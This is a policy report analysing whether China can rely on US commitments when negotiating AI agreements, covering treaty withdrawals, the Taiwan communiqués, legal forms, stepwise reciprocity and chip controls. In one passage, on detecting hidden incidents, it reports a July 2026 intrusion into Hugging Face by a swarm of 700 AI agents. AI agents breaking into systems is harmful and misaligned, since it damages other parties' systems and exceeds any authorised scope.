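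Fan Gaoyue similarly predicted in 2018 that the United States would sooner or later lose its leadership of the world if it kept breaking its word. In 2025 Yu offered some evidence, citing a Pew survey which found that more than half of adults in 19 of 24 countries lacked confidence in Trump's leadership. But people who distrust a president may still expect his country to keep a particular treaty. Yan's theory is also mainly about smaller states choosing whom to follow. China does not intend to follow the United States, so the theory does little to help China judge whether a specific agreement would last.

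### Chinese dissent

None of the Chinese writers cited here argues that US commitments are reliable in a particular field. Fan Gaoyue came closest, conceding that earlier US governments "seldom pulled out of signed agreements", though he also called American capriciousness about treaties an old tradition. Outside China, a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* (Romero and Patrick 2026), found that the second Trump administration's record on multilateral cooperation varies by issue and institution. Some Chinese scholars may hold a similar view but be unable to publish it safely.

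Zhang Yuyan, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), thinks the United States can withdraw only so far. According to Pekingnology's *Zhang Yuyan on the Trump Administration’s Trade War*, he thinks Trump is bypassing the World Trade Organization to rewrite the rules of the world economy, but must still deal with the global system to achieve his aims. A government that wants new rules will need some agreements, though it may insist on better terms.

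Other scholars depart from the official line on arms control. Han Kedi, also of CASS, wrote in *Russian and American Nuclear Forces, Nuclear Strategies and Nuclear Negotiations* that both Russia and the United States seek overwhelming nuclear superiority and plan to strike first. Han warned that if the two failed to draw other countries into talks, they might revise the INF Treaty to limit missiles in Europe and allow them in Asia. The revised treaty would harm China even if Washington kept to it.

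In a January 2020 article for the Carnegie Endowment, the nuclear policy scholar Tong Zhao questioned Beijing's refusal to take part, arguing that if Chinese participation in some arms control measures could help US–Russian arms control survive, it would be worth "serious Chinese efforts". His argument assumes that China can help agreements last, whereas most of the explanations above attribute the problem entirely to Washington. Later that year Zhao wrote that China's arms control experts are scattered and lack a strong voice. Policymakers may therefore not hear his argument or those of the sceptics.

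Chinese experts also disagree about what agreements are for. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes one school that treats nuclear weapons as only one part of relations between states, and another that focuses on whether either side has a reason to attack first or build more weapons. The first school has wide influence among international relations scholars and diplomats. Its members might want better relations before signing any agreement, while members of the second could value a limited agreement even with a rival they distrust, if it reduced the incentive to strike first while it lasted.

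### What each explanation implies

The table shows what each explanation, if correct, would mean for a country negotiating with Washington. The implications are this report's inferences, because the Chinese scholars were mostly explaining past US withdrawals and gave little advice on drafting new agreements.

| Main cause | When Washington would leave | What would help a partner | What fits badly |
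|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | When the agreement stops paying | Benefits that continue for as long as the United States stays | Repeated exits from and returns to UNESCO |
| Party alternation | When the other party wins the White House | Support in both parties and limits set by Congress | George W. Bush stayed in the INF Treaty and rejoined UNESCO |
| One president | When that president chooses | Waiting for a successor | The ABM exit in 2002; Biden never restored the Iran deal |
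| Balance of power | When the agreement no longer suits its relative strength | Enough strength to make leaving costly | The Paris and UNESCO exits |

These authors also do not apply their explanations to an agreement on artificial intelligence. Zhao Minghao and Qiu mention AI, but as a field in which Trump keeps up pressure on China while seeking stable relations.

If the United States breaks commitments out of self-interest, its partners will find it hard to predict how Washington will judge its interests. Obama thought the Iran deal was worth the sanctions relief, and Trump did not. A partner can make an agreement valuable to the United States as a whole, but a president who values other things may still withdraw from it.

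Domestic support for an agreement can also fade. The Senate approved the INF Treaty almost unanimously, but Guo found that three decades later Republicans largely supported withdrawal and Democrats opposed it. A partner worried about party politics would therefore want more than a large initial vote. It might look for American companies or regions that keep benefiting from the agreement, or for a law requiring Congress to approve withdrawal, although a court might strike it down.

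Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a partner could wait for the next president. Waiting worked for only four years with the Paris Agreement, which the United States rejoined in 2021. If Wang Lei is right that the change in US strategy will last, the next president may be no easier to hold to an agreement.

The balance of power has the most awkward implication for China because, if Guo is right, China's growing strength could bring Washington to negotiate and later give it a reason to leave the agreement. Guo wrote that Washington and Moscow began negotiating limits on their nuclear weapons only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, around 1970, which suggests that a stronger China would get more serious offers. But he also wrote that the United States signed the INF Treaty when the balance was shifting in its favor, with the Soviet Union destroying 1,846 missiles to America's 846,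 and left when it felt it was losing its lead.

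## What legal form Beijing wants for an agreement on AI

China's longest-running complaint about an American promise concerns Taiwan, and the central dispute is whether that promise was binding. The two governments issued joint communiqués in 1972, 1978 and 1982 that set the terms of their relations. Beijing calls them international obligations, while Washington treats them as statements of policy. An AI agreement issued as a joint statement could lead to the same dispute.

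### Taiwan and the 1982 communiqué

The communiqué of 17 August 1982 dealt with US arms sales to Taiwan, an issue the United States and China had not settled when they opened diplomatic relations in 1979. In it, the United States says that it does not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to the island, that sales will not exceed recent levels, and that it "intends gradually to reduce" them (American Institute in Taiwan, *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)*). The text sets no date or amount for the reduction and provides no way to settle disputes.

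In an internal memo written the same day as the communiqué, Ronald Reagan said that US willingness to reduce arms sales to Taiwan was "conditioned absolutely" on China's commitment to a peaceful solution. The communiqué is vaguer. It says only that the United States made its statement "having in mind" what both sides had said, including China's description of peaceful reunification as its fundamental policy. Beijing did have some warning of the condition, because Reagan said in a public statement (Reagan Library, 1982) that he expected China's approach to stay peaceful and that sales would continue under the Taiwan Relations Act, the 1979 law that commits the United States to supply the weapons Taiwan needs to defend itself.

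On 14 July 1982 a US envoy also assured Taiwan's president, Chiang Ching-kuo, among other things, that the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending its arms sales to Taiwan or to consult Beijing about them. The cables containing these assurances stayed secret until 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026).

US officials told Congress that the communiqué was not binding. *Determining U.S. Relations with China* (1987), in which the conservative Heritage Foundation argues for continued arms sales, quotes the hearings. John Holdridge, the State Department's top official for East Asia, called the communiqué "not a treaty or an agreement but a statement of future U.S. policy". The department's legal adviser said that it "cannot bind any future President". In a statement issued with the communiqué, the Chinese foreign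 ministry had called it an agreement.

A commentary in China Daily (2022) argued that all three communiqués are binding treaties, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers written agreements between states "whatever its particular designation". A document's title doesn't determine whether it is a treaty, but the same definition covers only agreements governed by international law, which depends on whether both governments intended to bind themselves. State Department rules use the same test and also require precise wording. A promise to reduce sales "gradually" is not precise, and US officials said from the start that they did not intend to be bound. Washington therefore has the better legal case, but it may still have broken its word, because a government can also break a political commitment.

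Beijing and Washington each accuse the other of breaking their agreement on US arms sales to Taiwan. Jiang Chenglong wrote in *Facts on the arms sales* (2024), an explainer for China Daily, that the sales place US domestic law above international obligations and violate estoppel, a rule that can stop a state from going back on a position others have relied on. In *Taiwan arms sale raises question over US intentions* (2017), Song Xiaozhuang conceded that the US pledge was only an agreement and not a US law, but argued that by selling more weapons Washington had shown it did not mean to carry the pledge out. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The U.S. Government's Taiwan Policy Framework* (2026), successive US administrations have held that the sales must continue because China has failed to reduce the threat to Taiwan and has at times increased it. Reagan's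 condition is central to this dispute, but the two governments never wrote it into their shared text.

China's official position is that US commitments on Taiwan still bind the United States after a change of president. On 7 May 2026, a week before Donald Trump visited Beijing, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that the United States must honour the communiqués and previous administrations' commitments on Taiwan, and called both "international obligations" (Xinhua's *US adherence to one-China principle, three joint communiques is prerequisite* (2026)). This comes close to a general rule that each president must keep the last one's promises, but Lin applied it only to Taiwan.

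The oral assurances to Taiwan have gained support in Washington. The Congressional Research Service counts 11 laws since 2017 that mention them, though mostly in passages stating Congress's opinion. A pending bill would let Congress review any presidential decision to pause arms sales. Since 2020, US administrations have also listed the Taiwan Relations Act ahead of the communiqués as a guide to policy.

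Trump has been less committed to the assurances. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that he discussed the arms sales with Xi Jinping in May 2026 and asked reporters whether he was supposed to refuse because of "an agreement that was signed in 1982", although nobody had signed it. He was also holding up an arms package worth $12 billion to $14 billion, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". Whether he broke the assurance depends on whether it covers future consultation, since the original cable says that the United States had "not agreed" to consult Beijing but does not say that it never would. In this case, China benefited from a president who felt free to ignore a predecessor's promise.

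No Chinese source cited here connects the communiqués with an agreement on AI. An outside analyst could still infer from the communiqués that a joint statement should say whether it is binding and spell out any conditions. Disputes over Taiwan could also disrupt an AI arrangement directly. Davenport notes that in July 2024 China cited US arms sales to the island when it broke off talks with Washington on reducing nuclear risks.

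### Binding treaties on nuclear weapons and space

Beijing asks for binding treaties in multilateral arms control. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. In 1994 it gave the United States, Russia, Britain and France a draft treaty in which all five would make the same pledge to one another, and it renewed the proposal in 2024. That year, however, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department said the nuclear powers could conclude a treaty or make a political statement.

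China has accepted political statements on nuclear weapons before. It exchanged no-first-use pledges with Russia in 1994. In 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would stop aiming strategic nuclear missiles at each other, a promise that neither country could verify.

A no-first-use treaty would require little of China, whose declared policy already rules out using nuclear weapons first, but the United States would have to give up a threat it uses to protect allies such as Japan and South Korea. Beijing would therefore have reason to want a binding treaty even if it trusted American promises completely.

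The proposal on space weapons is more detailed. China and Russia submitted a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in 2008 and revised it in 2014. It would ban weapons in orbit and the use of force against other countries' satellites. Washington objected that the draft had no means of verification and let countries build ground-launched anti-satellite missiles, which China had tested in 2007.

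The draft's exit clause is almost identical to the six-month "supreme interests" clause that the United States had used to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002 and would later use to leave the INF Treaty. China helped write the draft when the ABM withdrawal was still recent, yet it proposed no stricter rule. It may have wanted the same freedom to leave, or Russia may have insisted on the clause. The draft also predates Trump's presidency, so it cannot show what Beijing would propose today.

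### Autonomous weapons and the military AI summits

In 2016 China supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, modelled on the existing ban on blinding lasers. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It defined these weapons narrowly, as ones that work without human control from start to finish and that nobody can switch off once they have started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so the ban would not affect most military AI, including China's. When the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, the United States voted in favour and China abstained.

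China's record is also uneven at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint". At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States was among the 35 countries that signed.

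None of these texts was binding, yet China endorsed one and declined two, so legal form alone cannot explain its choices. The texts also became more specific with each summit, and the summits took place outside the United Nations, although Beijing prefers to discuss such rules within it.

### What the 2023 initiative and the 2025 plan ask for

Two government documents set out what China wants from international rules on AI in general. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for norms and standards based on broad consensus, and for discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. It also asks all countries, especially the major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing military AI. The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang spoke at an AI conference in Shanghai. It treats the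 UN as the main channel, and much of it covers technical standards, shared infrastructure and help for developing countries.

Both documents call for AI rules made through the UN, but neither calls for a binding treaty or specifies how binding the rules should be. Neither mentions US withdrawals from earlier agreements. As formal government documents, they are the best evidence of the legal form Beijing wants. China has been much more explicit about legal obligations for nuclear arsenals, where other countries would have to make the largest cuts.

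### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint text. According to the American account, the US side raised the misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese account, Beijing protested against US restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. The two governments held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

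Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed nothing, but each government published the point in nearly the same words, the closest match between any of the American and Chinese accounts. The statement did not cover the use of AI in early warning or in advising commanders, or how either side would check the other. Biden left office two months later, and because the understanding had no exit procedure, Trump could have dropped it without telling anyone.

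After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, say that the leaders discussed the idea in May without formalising it. A more enthusiastic commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

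US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the two countries now had a dialogue on AI, and that Washington had proposed that they notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) was vaguer and described the talks as part of consultations on the economy and trade.

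Days later, at their Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which their governments announced in separate statements. The American statement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and said that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred name for the technology. The Chinese statement was one page long and light on detail, according to an Associated Press report published as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The AP's summary of that statement includes the incident mechanism and a November dialogue but no agreement about the name.

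The Chinese statement also said that the two sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Associated Press reported no such plan for the AI channel. Such a memorandum need not be binding, but it gives both sides a single text. For AI, each side has only its own description of a mechanism that neither has defined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still did not identify who would staff the channel.

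Chinese experts who commented on these steps favored working arrangements and did not ask for a treaty. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the notification system "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", because it rests on vulnerabilities they share. He wanted named contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was speaking about the summit as a whole rather than AI specifically. He told the Associated Press that regular contact between officials and crisis mechanisms could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Neither mentioned past US withdrawals from agreements.

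### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Reuters report cites no joint text and no Chinese version of the agreement.

Bessent first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions", then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first wording forbids a drone from picking and attacking a single truck without asking an operator, while the second may allow it, since one truck is hardly a major action. The two governments would have had to choose between these wordings in a joint text.

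Xi publicly called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). His call fits Bessent's account but is much more general. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

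It is doubtful whether the promised November dialogue took place. EconoTimes described it on 17 November as still due, and there has been no clear public sign of a separate meeting of officials since then. The two September statements also promised different things. The American statement promised the next "exchange" by November, which The Korea Times said probably meant the leaders' own meeting. If so, the leaders kept the promise. The Chinese statement, as the Associated Press summarised it, promised a dialogue specifically on AI, which hardly describes a summit that also covered tariffs, farm goods and the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments could therefore disagree about whether the promise was kept, just as the 1982 communiqué led to a dispute over a condition.

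Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters reported that tariff cuts and the trade truce were left for that meeting, and did not mention any text on AI. A wider G20 agreement is unlikely. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States has asked the group not to govern AI, and quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

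Since 2024 China and the United States have reached four understandings on AI, counting the one in Shenzhen that Bessent described, and none has a joint text. It is hard to tell whether Beijing prefers this form, because the present US government has shown no interest in a treaty. Beijing may be accepting the only form available, or it may like weak forms because they do not constrain its own military. It may also have decided that even a stronger form would not keep the United States to its commitments, but no Chinese source cited here gives that as the reason.

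### One duty in three forms

To see how much the choice of legal form would matter, suppose that in 2027 the United States and China each agree to tell the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system developed on its territory has caused, or is about to cause, serious harm in the other country. Suppose also that a new US president who dislikes the arrangement takes office on 20 January 2029.

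If the duty is in a Senate treaty, up to 67 senators had to vote for it. If the treaty has the usual clause allowing exit on six months' notice, the new president can give notice on 20 January 2029 without asking the Senate, and the duty ends on 20 July. The drafters could make this harder by leaving out the exit clause, because the Vienna Convention would then allow exit only in narrow cases and with at least a year's notice. Congress could also forbid withdrawal without its consent, as it did for NATO, though the president might challenge that law in court.

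An executive agreement with the same withdrawal clause as a treaty ends on the same day and in the same way, and China has the same rights under international law. But no senator has voted for the executive agreement, so fewer people in Washington will feel that the president is undoing their work by withdrawing.

In the third version, each government announces in its own words that it intends to inform the other promptly of serious AI incidents. The new president can stop providing this information immediately, without announcing it.

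| Form | How the successor ends it | Earliest end | What China could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Written notice, no Senate vote | 20 July 2029 | Nothing unlawful if the president followed the clause; a breach if the United States stopped reporting earlier |
| Executive agreement | Written notice | 20 July 2029 | The same |
| Parallel statements | Stops reporting, with or without an announcement | 20 January 2029 | The United States broke a political promise, if both statements promised the same thing |

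A binding agreement would therefore give China six months' notice and a public announcement. The announcement may matter more than the six months, because China would then know that it could no longer count on being warned.

But a hostile president could stay in the treaty and decide that hardly any incident is "serious". China would struggle to notice, because it cannot easily tell whether Washington had no incidents to report or chose not to report them. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If similar agents broke into a Chinese company's computers, the company might detect the intrusion without ever learning where it came from. The agreement's legal form does little to solve this problem, but clear definitions and an independent way to detect incidents would help.

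The US government also depends on AI companies to tell it what has happened. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan for an alert system left out the private sector. A president could keep the treaty but cancel the rule requiring companies to report, leaving the government with little to pass on. If Congress made that rule a statute, repealing it would take a new act of Congress, so it could be harder to undo than the treaty it supported. The Taiwan Relations Act, also a statute, has lasted since 1979 despite Beijing's objections. No Chinese source cited here asks for a US statute to back an AI agreement.

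If the duty to report existed only in parallel statements, China could also legally suspend its own reports over an arms sale to Taiwan, as it did with the nuclear talks in 2024. A treaty would rule this out unless it included a right to suspend reporting.

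## Reciprocity and step-by-step exchange

A promise with no guarantee behind it can still be worth accepting if the first step is small. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist and strategist Thomas Schelling described two people who each agree to give a large sum to charity if the other does. Whoever pays first risks being the only one who pays. If they divide the sum into small payments and take turns, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a small payment. In this form of reciprocity, each side takes its next step only if the other takes a matching one.

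### The arithmetic of small steps

Suppose China gains 10 from an agreement if the United States keeps it and loses 30 if the United States does not. If *p* is the chance that the United States keeps it, China's expected gain is 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. A Chinese government that put the chance at 60% would refuse the agreement, even though it thought the United States would probably keep it.

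If the agreement is divided into six equal steps, China loses 5 for each step on which the United States cheats. If an unreliable United States cheats at the first step, and China notices and stops, China loses 5 instead of 30. The expected value becomes 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*), so the agreement is worth trying whenever *p* is above one third. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Arrangement | China's loss if the United States is unreliable | Chance of reliability needed |
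|---|---|---|
| One large bargain | 30 | 75% |
| Six equal steps, cheating at the first | 5 | 33% |
| Twelve equal steps, cheating at the first | 2.5 | 20% |
| Six equal steps, China notices only after the third | 15 | 60% |
| Six steps with half the value in the last, cheating at the last | 10 | 50% |

The small steps let China find out whether the United States is reliable while putting less at risk, although they do not make the country any more reliable. They also give Washington a reason to continue, because if it stops, it loses what China would have done in the remaining steps.

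The last row describes a partner who cooperates until the stakes are high. China gains 5 from the first five steps and then loses 15 on the sixth. A change of president could have the same effect without anyone planning it, if one president carries out the easy steps and the next refuses the hard one. With equal steps, China would still come out ahead, because it would have gained about 8 before losing 5.

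### Where small steps fail

The method depends on noticing a breach quickly. That was easy with the INF Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement, because Donald Trump announced each exit. Hidden cheating is much harder to deal with. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market US think tank R Street, notes that the Soviet Union began a huge secret weapons programme immediately after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The countries that complied did not notice, so they had no reason to stop complying. If China never noticed that the United States was cheating, it would lose the full 30, however many steps the agreement had.

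Some AI commitments also cannot be divided into smaller steps. Suppose the two governments agree to tell each other about dangerous flaws they find in widely used models. A partial description is useless unless it identifies the flaw, and once it does, the other government knows the secret. The side that disclosed first cannot take the information back if the other stays silent. The governments could start with less important flaws, but one that shares those may still withhold the important ones.

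Safety testing raises a milder version of this problem. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that learning how to test a model for a dangerous capability may indirectly help someone build that capability. He still thinks the two countries could share fairly general information about their tests.

A pause in AI development looks easier to divide into steps, since each side could stop for a week at a time. But if a week's lead could become permanent, cheating on a single step might do nearly as much damage as cheating on the whole agreement. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a US security publication, argues that an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last.

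### Trade promises from 2018 to Phase One

The United States and China have more practice exchanging promises on trade than on any other subject. On 2 June 2019 China's State Council Information Office published a white paper that accused Washington of backtracking three times. In March 2018, after the two sides reached a preliminary understanding on Chinese purchases, Washington announced tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods. On 19 May 2018 the two governments issued a joint statement, which Beijing took as an agreement not to fight a trade war, but ten days later Washington revived the tariff plan. In May 2019, when a full agreement was apparently close, Washington raised tariffs on $200 billion of goods from 10% to 25%.

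The United States said that China had backtracked first in that last episode. Robert Lighthizer, then the US trade representative, said China had retreated from specific commitments in the draft. China replied in the white paper that negotiators normally propose changes until the text is final. The second accusation is the strongest of the three because it concerns a statement the two governments had published, while the 2019 dispute was about a draft that neither had signed.

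The white paper said a deal required Washington to remove all the additional tariffs, set realistic targets for Chinese purchases and accept a balanced text. It did not ask for a penalty if the United States later withdrew.

China and the United States signed the Phase One trade agreement on 15 January 2020. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels, and Washington halved one set of tariffs. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, calculated that China bought less than 60% of the total it had promised. An article in The National Interest, a US foreign policy magazine, cites Phase One as part of a Chinese pattern of "partial compliance, selective interpretation, and strategic delay". In a white paper of April 2025, the Chinese government blamed the pandemic and disrupted supply chains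 for the difficulties, and said Washington had violated the agreement by adding export controls and sanctions.

Under Phase One's rule for reciprocity, if talks about a violation failed, the complaining side could suspend one of its own obligations or impose a proportionate penalty. The other side could not retaliate if the complaint was in good faith. If it thought the complaint was in bad faith, its remedy was to leave the agreement on 60 days' notice. This rule let either side respond to a breach without ending the agreement, but the main Chinese promise was a total to be reached over two years, which made it hard to establish a breach early. The United States did not open a formal investigation into China's compliance until October 2025.

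### From Geneva to Busan

By April 2025 the United States was charging tariffs of 145% on most Chinese goods, and China was charging 125% on American ones. China had also begun to require export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and other products. In Geneva on 12 May each side cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days, and China promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April.

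The dispute over compliance began within three weeks of the Geneva statement. On 30 May Trump said that China had totally violated the agreement, and US officials complained that rare earth exports were still slow. China's commerce ministry answered on 2 June that the United States had undermined the agreement by warning companies against using AI chips made by the Chinese firm Huawei, halting sales of chip-design software and announcing that it would revoke Chinese students' visas. Neither side could point to a clear promise in the Geneva statement, which did not mention any of these three subjects or say how quickly China had to issue rare earth export licences.

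The two governments repaired the truce in London in June by trading specific measures. Washington lifted its restrictions on chip-design software, and China agreed to approve rare earth exports. According to the Wall Street Journal, China limited the new licences to six months. In August the governments extended the tariff truce by another 90 days.

A larger dispute followed talks in Madrid in mid-September. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions on listed companies to any firm at least 50% owned by those companies. Until then, unlisted subsidiaries could usually keep buying American technology. China's commerce ministry said the rule hit thousands of Chinese firms and was one of a series of restrictions Washington had introduced since Madrid. On 9 October China announced that even some foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths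 would need its permission. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called this a grab for power over global supply chains and denied that it was proportionate retaliation, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Afterwards, the United States suspended its subsidiaries rule and China suspended the October controls, each for a year. China also suspended, until 27 November 2026, a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, three other industrial minerals, to the United States. Stan (2026) pointed out in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* that China could restore that ban simply by letting the suspension lapse.

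The governments have kept renewing these arrangements. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, and a Board of Trade set up after the May 2026 summit held its first meeting on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). US officials said the Shenzhen talks that month would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

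The 2025 truce resembles the six-step model more than Phase One does. Each concession is limited, each side can withdraw its own, and the two sides repaired the truce within weeks of the accusations in May and October. But when either government thought the other had cheated, it retaliated, whereas China in the model simply stops. The threat of something worse then brought both back to negotiations. The truce may therefore have lasted more because each side could hurt the other than because the steps were small.

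No Chinese source cited here explains the short licences and one-year suspensions as China's response to American unreliability, though an outside analyst could see them that way. Washington also chose short terms, and either government gains new bargaining power when a term expires.

### Chip controls as a condition for AI talks

Beijing has long linked talks on AI to American restrictions on advanced chips. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the idea of AI safety talks "the cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy with the export controls. It later saw little disadvantage in taking part. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an article carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that China has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for AI talks. But in 2024 Chinese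 officials attended talks in Geneva without getting any relief, and used the meeting to protest against the restrictions.

The same article quotes an unnamed adviser to the Chinese government who thinks Beijing may no longer feel the need to link the two, because Chinese laboratories have released a series of impressive models since April 2026. One anonymous adviser is weak evidence, but the Beijing summit in May suggests the same. Before the summit, a paper for a US–China working group, published by the New York foreign policy organisation NCAFP (2026), listed easier high-tech export controls among China's aims. Afterwards, Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) reported Greer's statement that the two sides "did not talk about chip export controls". Trivium, a research firm, concluded that easing them was no longer one of Beijing's top priorities.

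Chinese regulators have themselves stopped companies from buying chips from Nvidia, the leading American supplier, because they fear dependence on the United States. The American commentator Mark MacCarthy writes in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026) that Beijing would accept a temporary gap in capability to avoid permanent dependence. If so, Washington has less to offer in return for Chinese steps on AI safety than it had in 2024.

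The November summit tested this more severely. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued new restrictions. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that data centres anywhere in the world now need a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, because Washington thinks buyers there may pass them on to China. Some uses remain exempt, such as Chinese companies renting capacity in data centres inside the United States.

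Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the next day that such practices "run counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said that the practices departed from the consensus between the two presidents and that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

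This November complaint about a broken promise was stronger than the ministry's language in June, when Washington closed what it called loopholes in its chip rules only weeks after the Beijing summit. At the time, the ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and discriminating against China, but Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) records no charge that Washington had broken an understanding.

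Neither ministry identified the promise. Stan describes an unwritten bargain under which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. US officials complained that rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly. Because the bargain is unwritten, an outsider cannot tell whether the chip rule broke it, or whether Washington thought the slow shipments had already freed it from the bargain.

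Of the Chinese officials cited here, these two spokespeople came closest to connecting US reliability with AI. But their statements concerned access to chips, and neither said what the broken consensus meant for an agreement on AI safety. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead and, by the American account, produced an understanding on military AI. Beijing therefore did not make relief from chip controls, or even a halt to new ones, a condition for that meeting. China was also hosting a summit of 21 Asia-Pacific economies that week and had reason not to disrupt it.

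Some Americans want to keep chips out of the AI talks. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes critics who suspect that Beijing will use the talks mainly to object to export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls. This would keep the talks clear of a dispute that neither side seems ready to settle. Each government would also have to answer a step on safety with another step on safety, such as one incident report for another. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the US research firm Rhodium Group, describes the US as still having to choose between trading the controls away and enforcing them strictly. Until Washington chooses, China cannot know whether a promise to relax them would last.

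### What Chinese experts mean by equal treatment

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gives the clearest account of what China would accept. *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai 2026) makes reciprocity the first of three principles for AI cooperation. Under this principle, the two countries could exchange ways of classifying risks, reports of safety incidents and methods of testing models. But neither side may write the standards while the other submits to inspection, and China would not treat American test results as an international standard.

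Dong Ting of Tsinghua University explains the suspicion behind this demand in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong uses the example of Mythos, a powerful model that the American company Anthropic built and released first to selected institutions. American institutions largely set the standards for judging the model, and access seemed to Dong to follow political alliances more closely than safety records. Dong accepts that the risks are real but complains that the same words can be used both to describe a danger and to justify shutting out a competitor.

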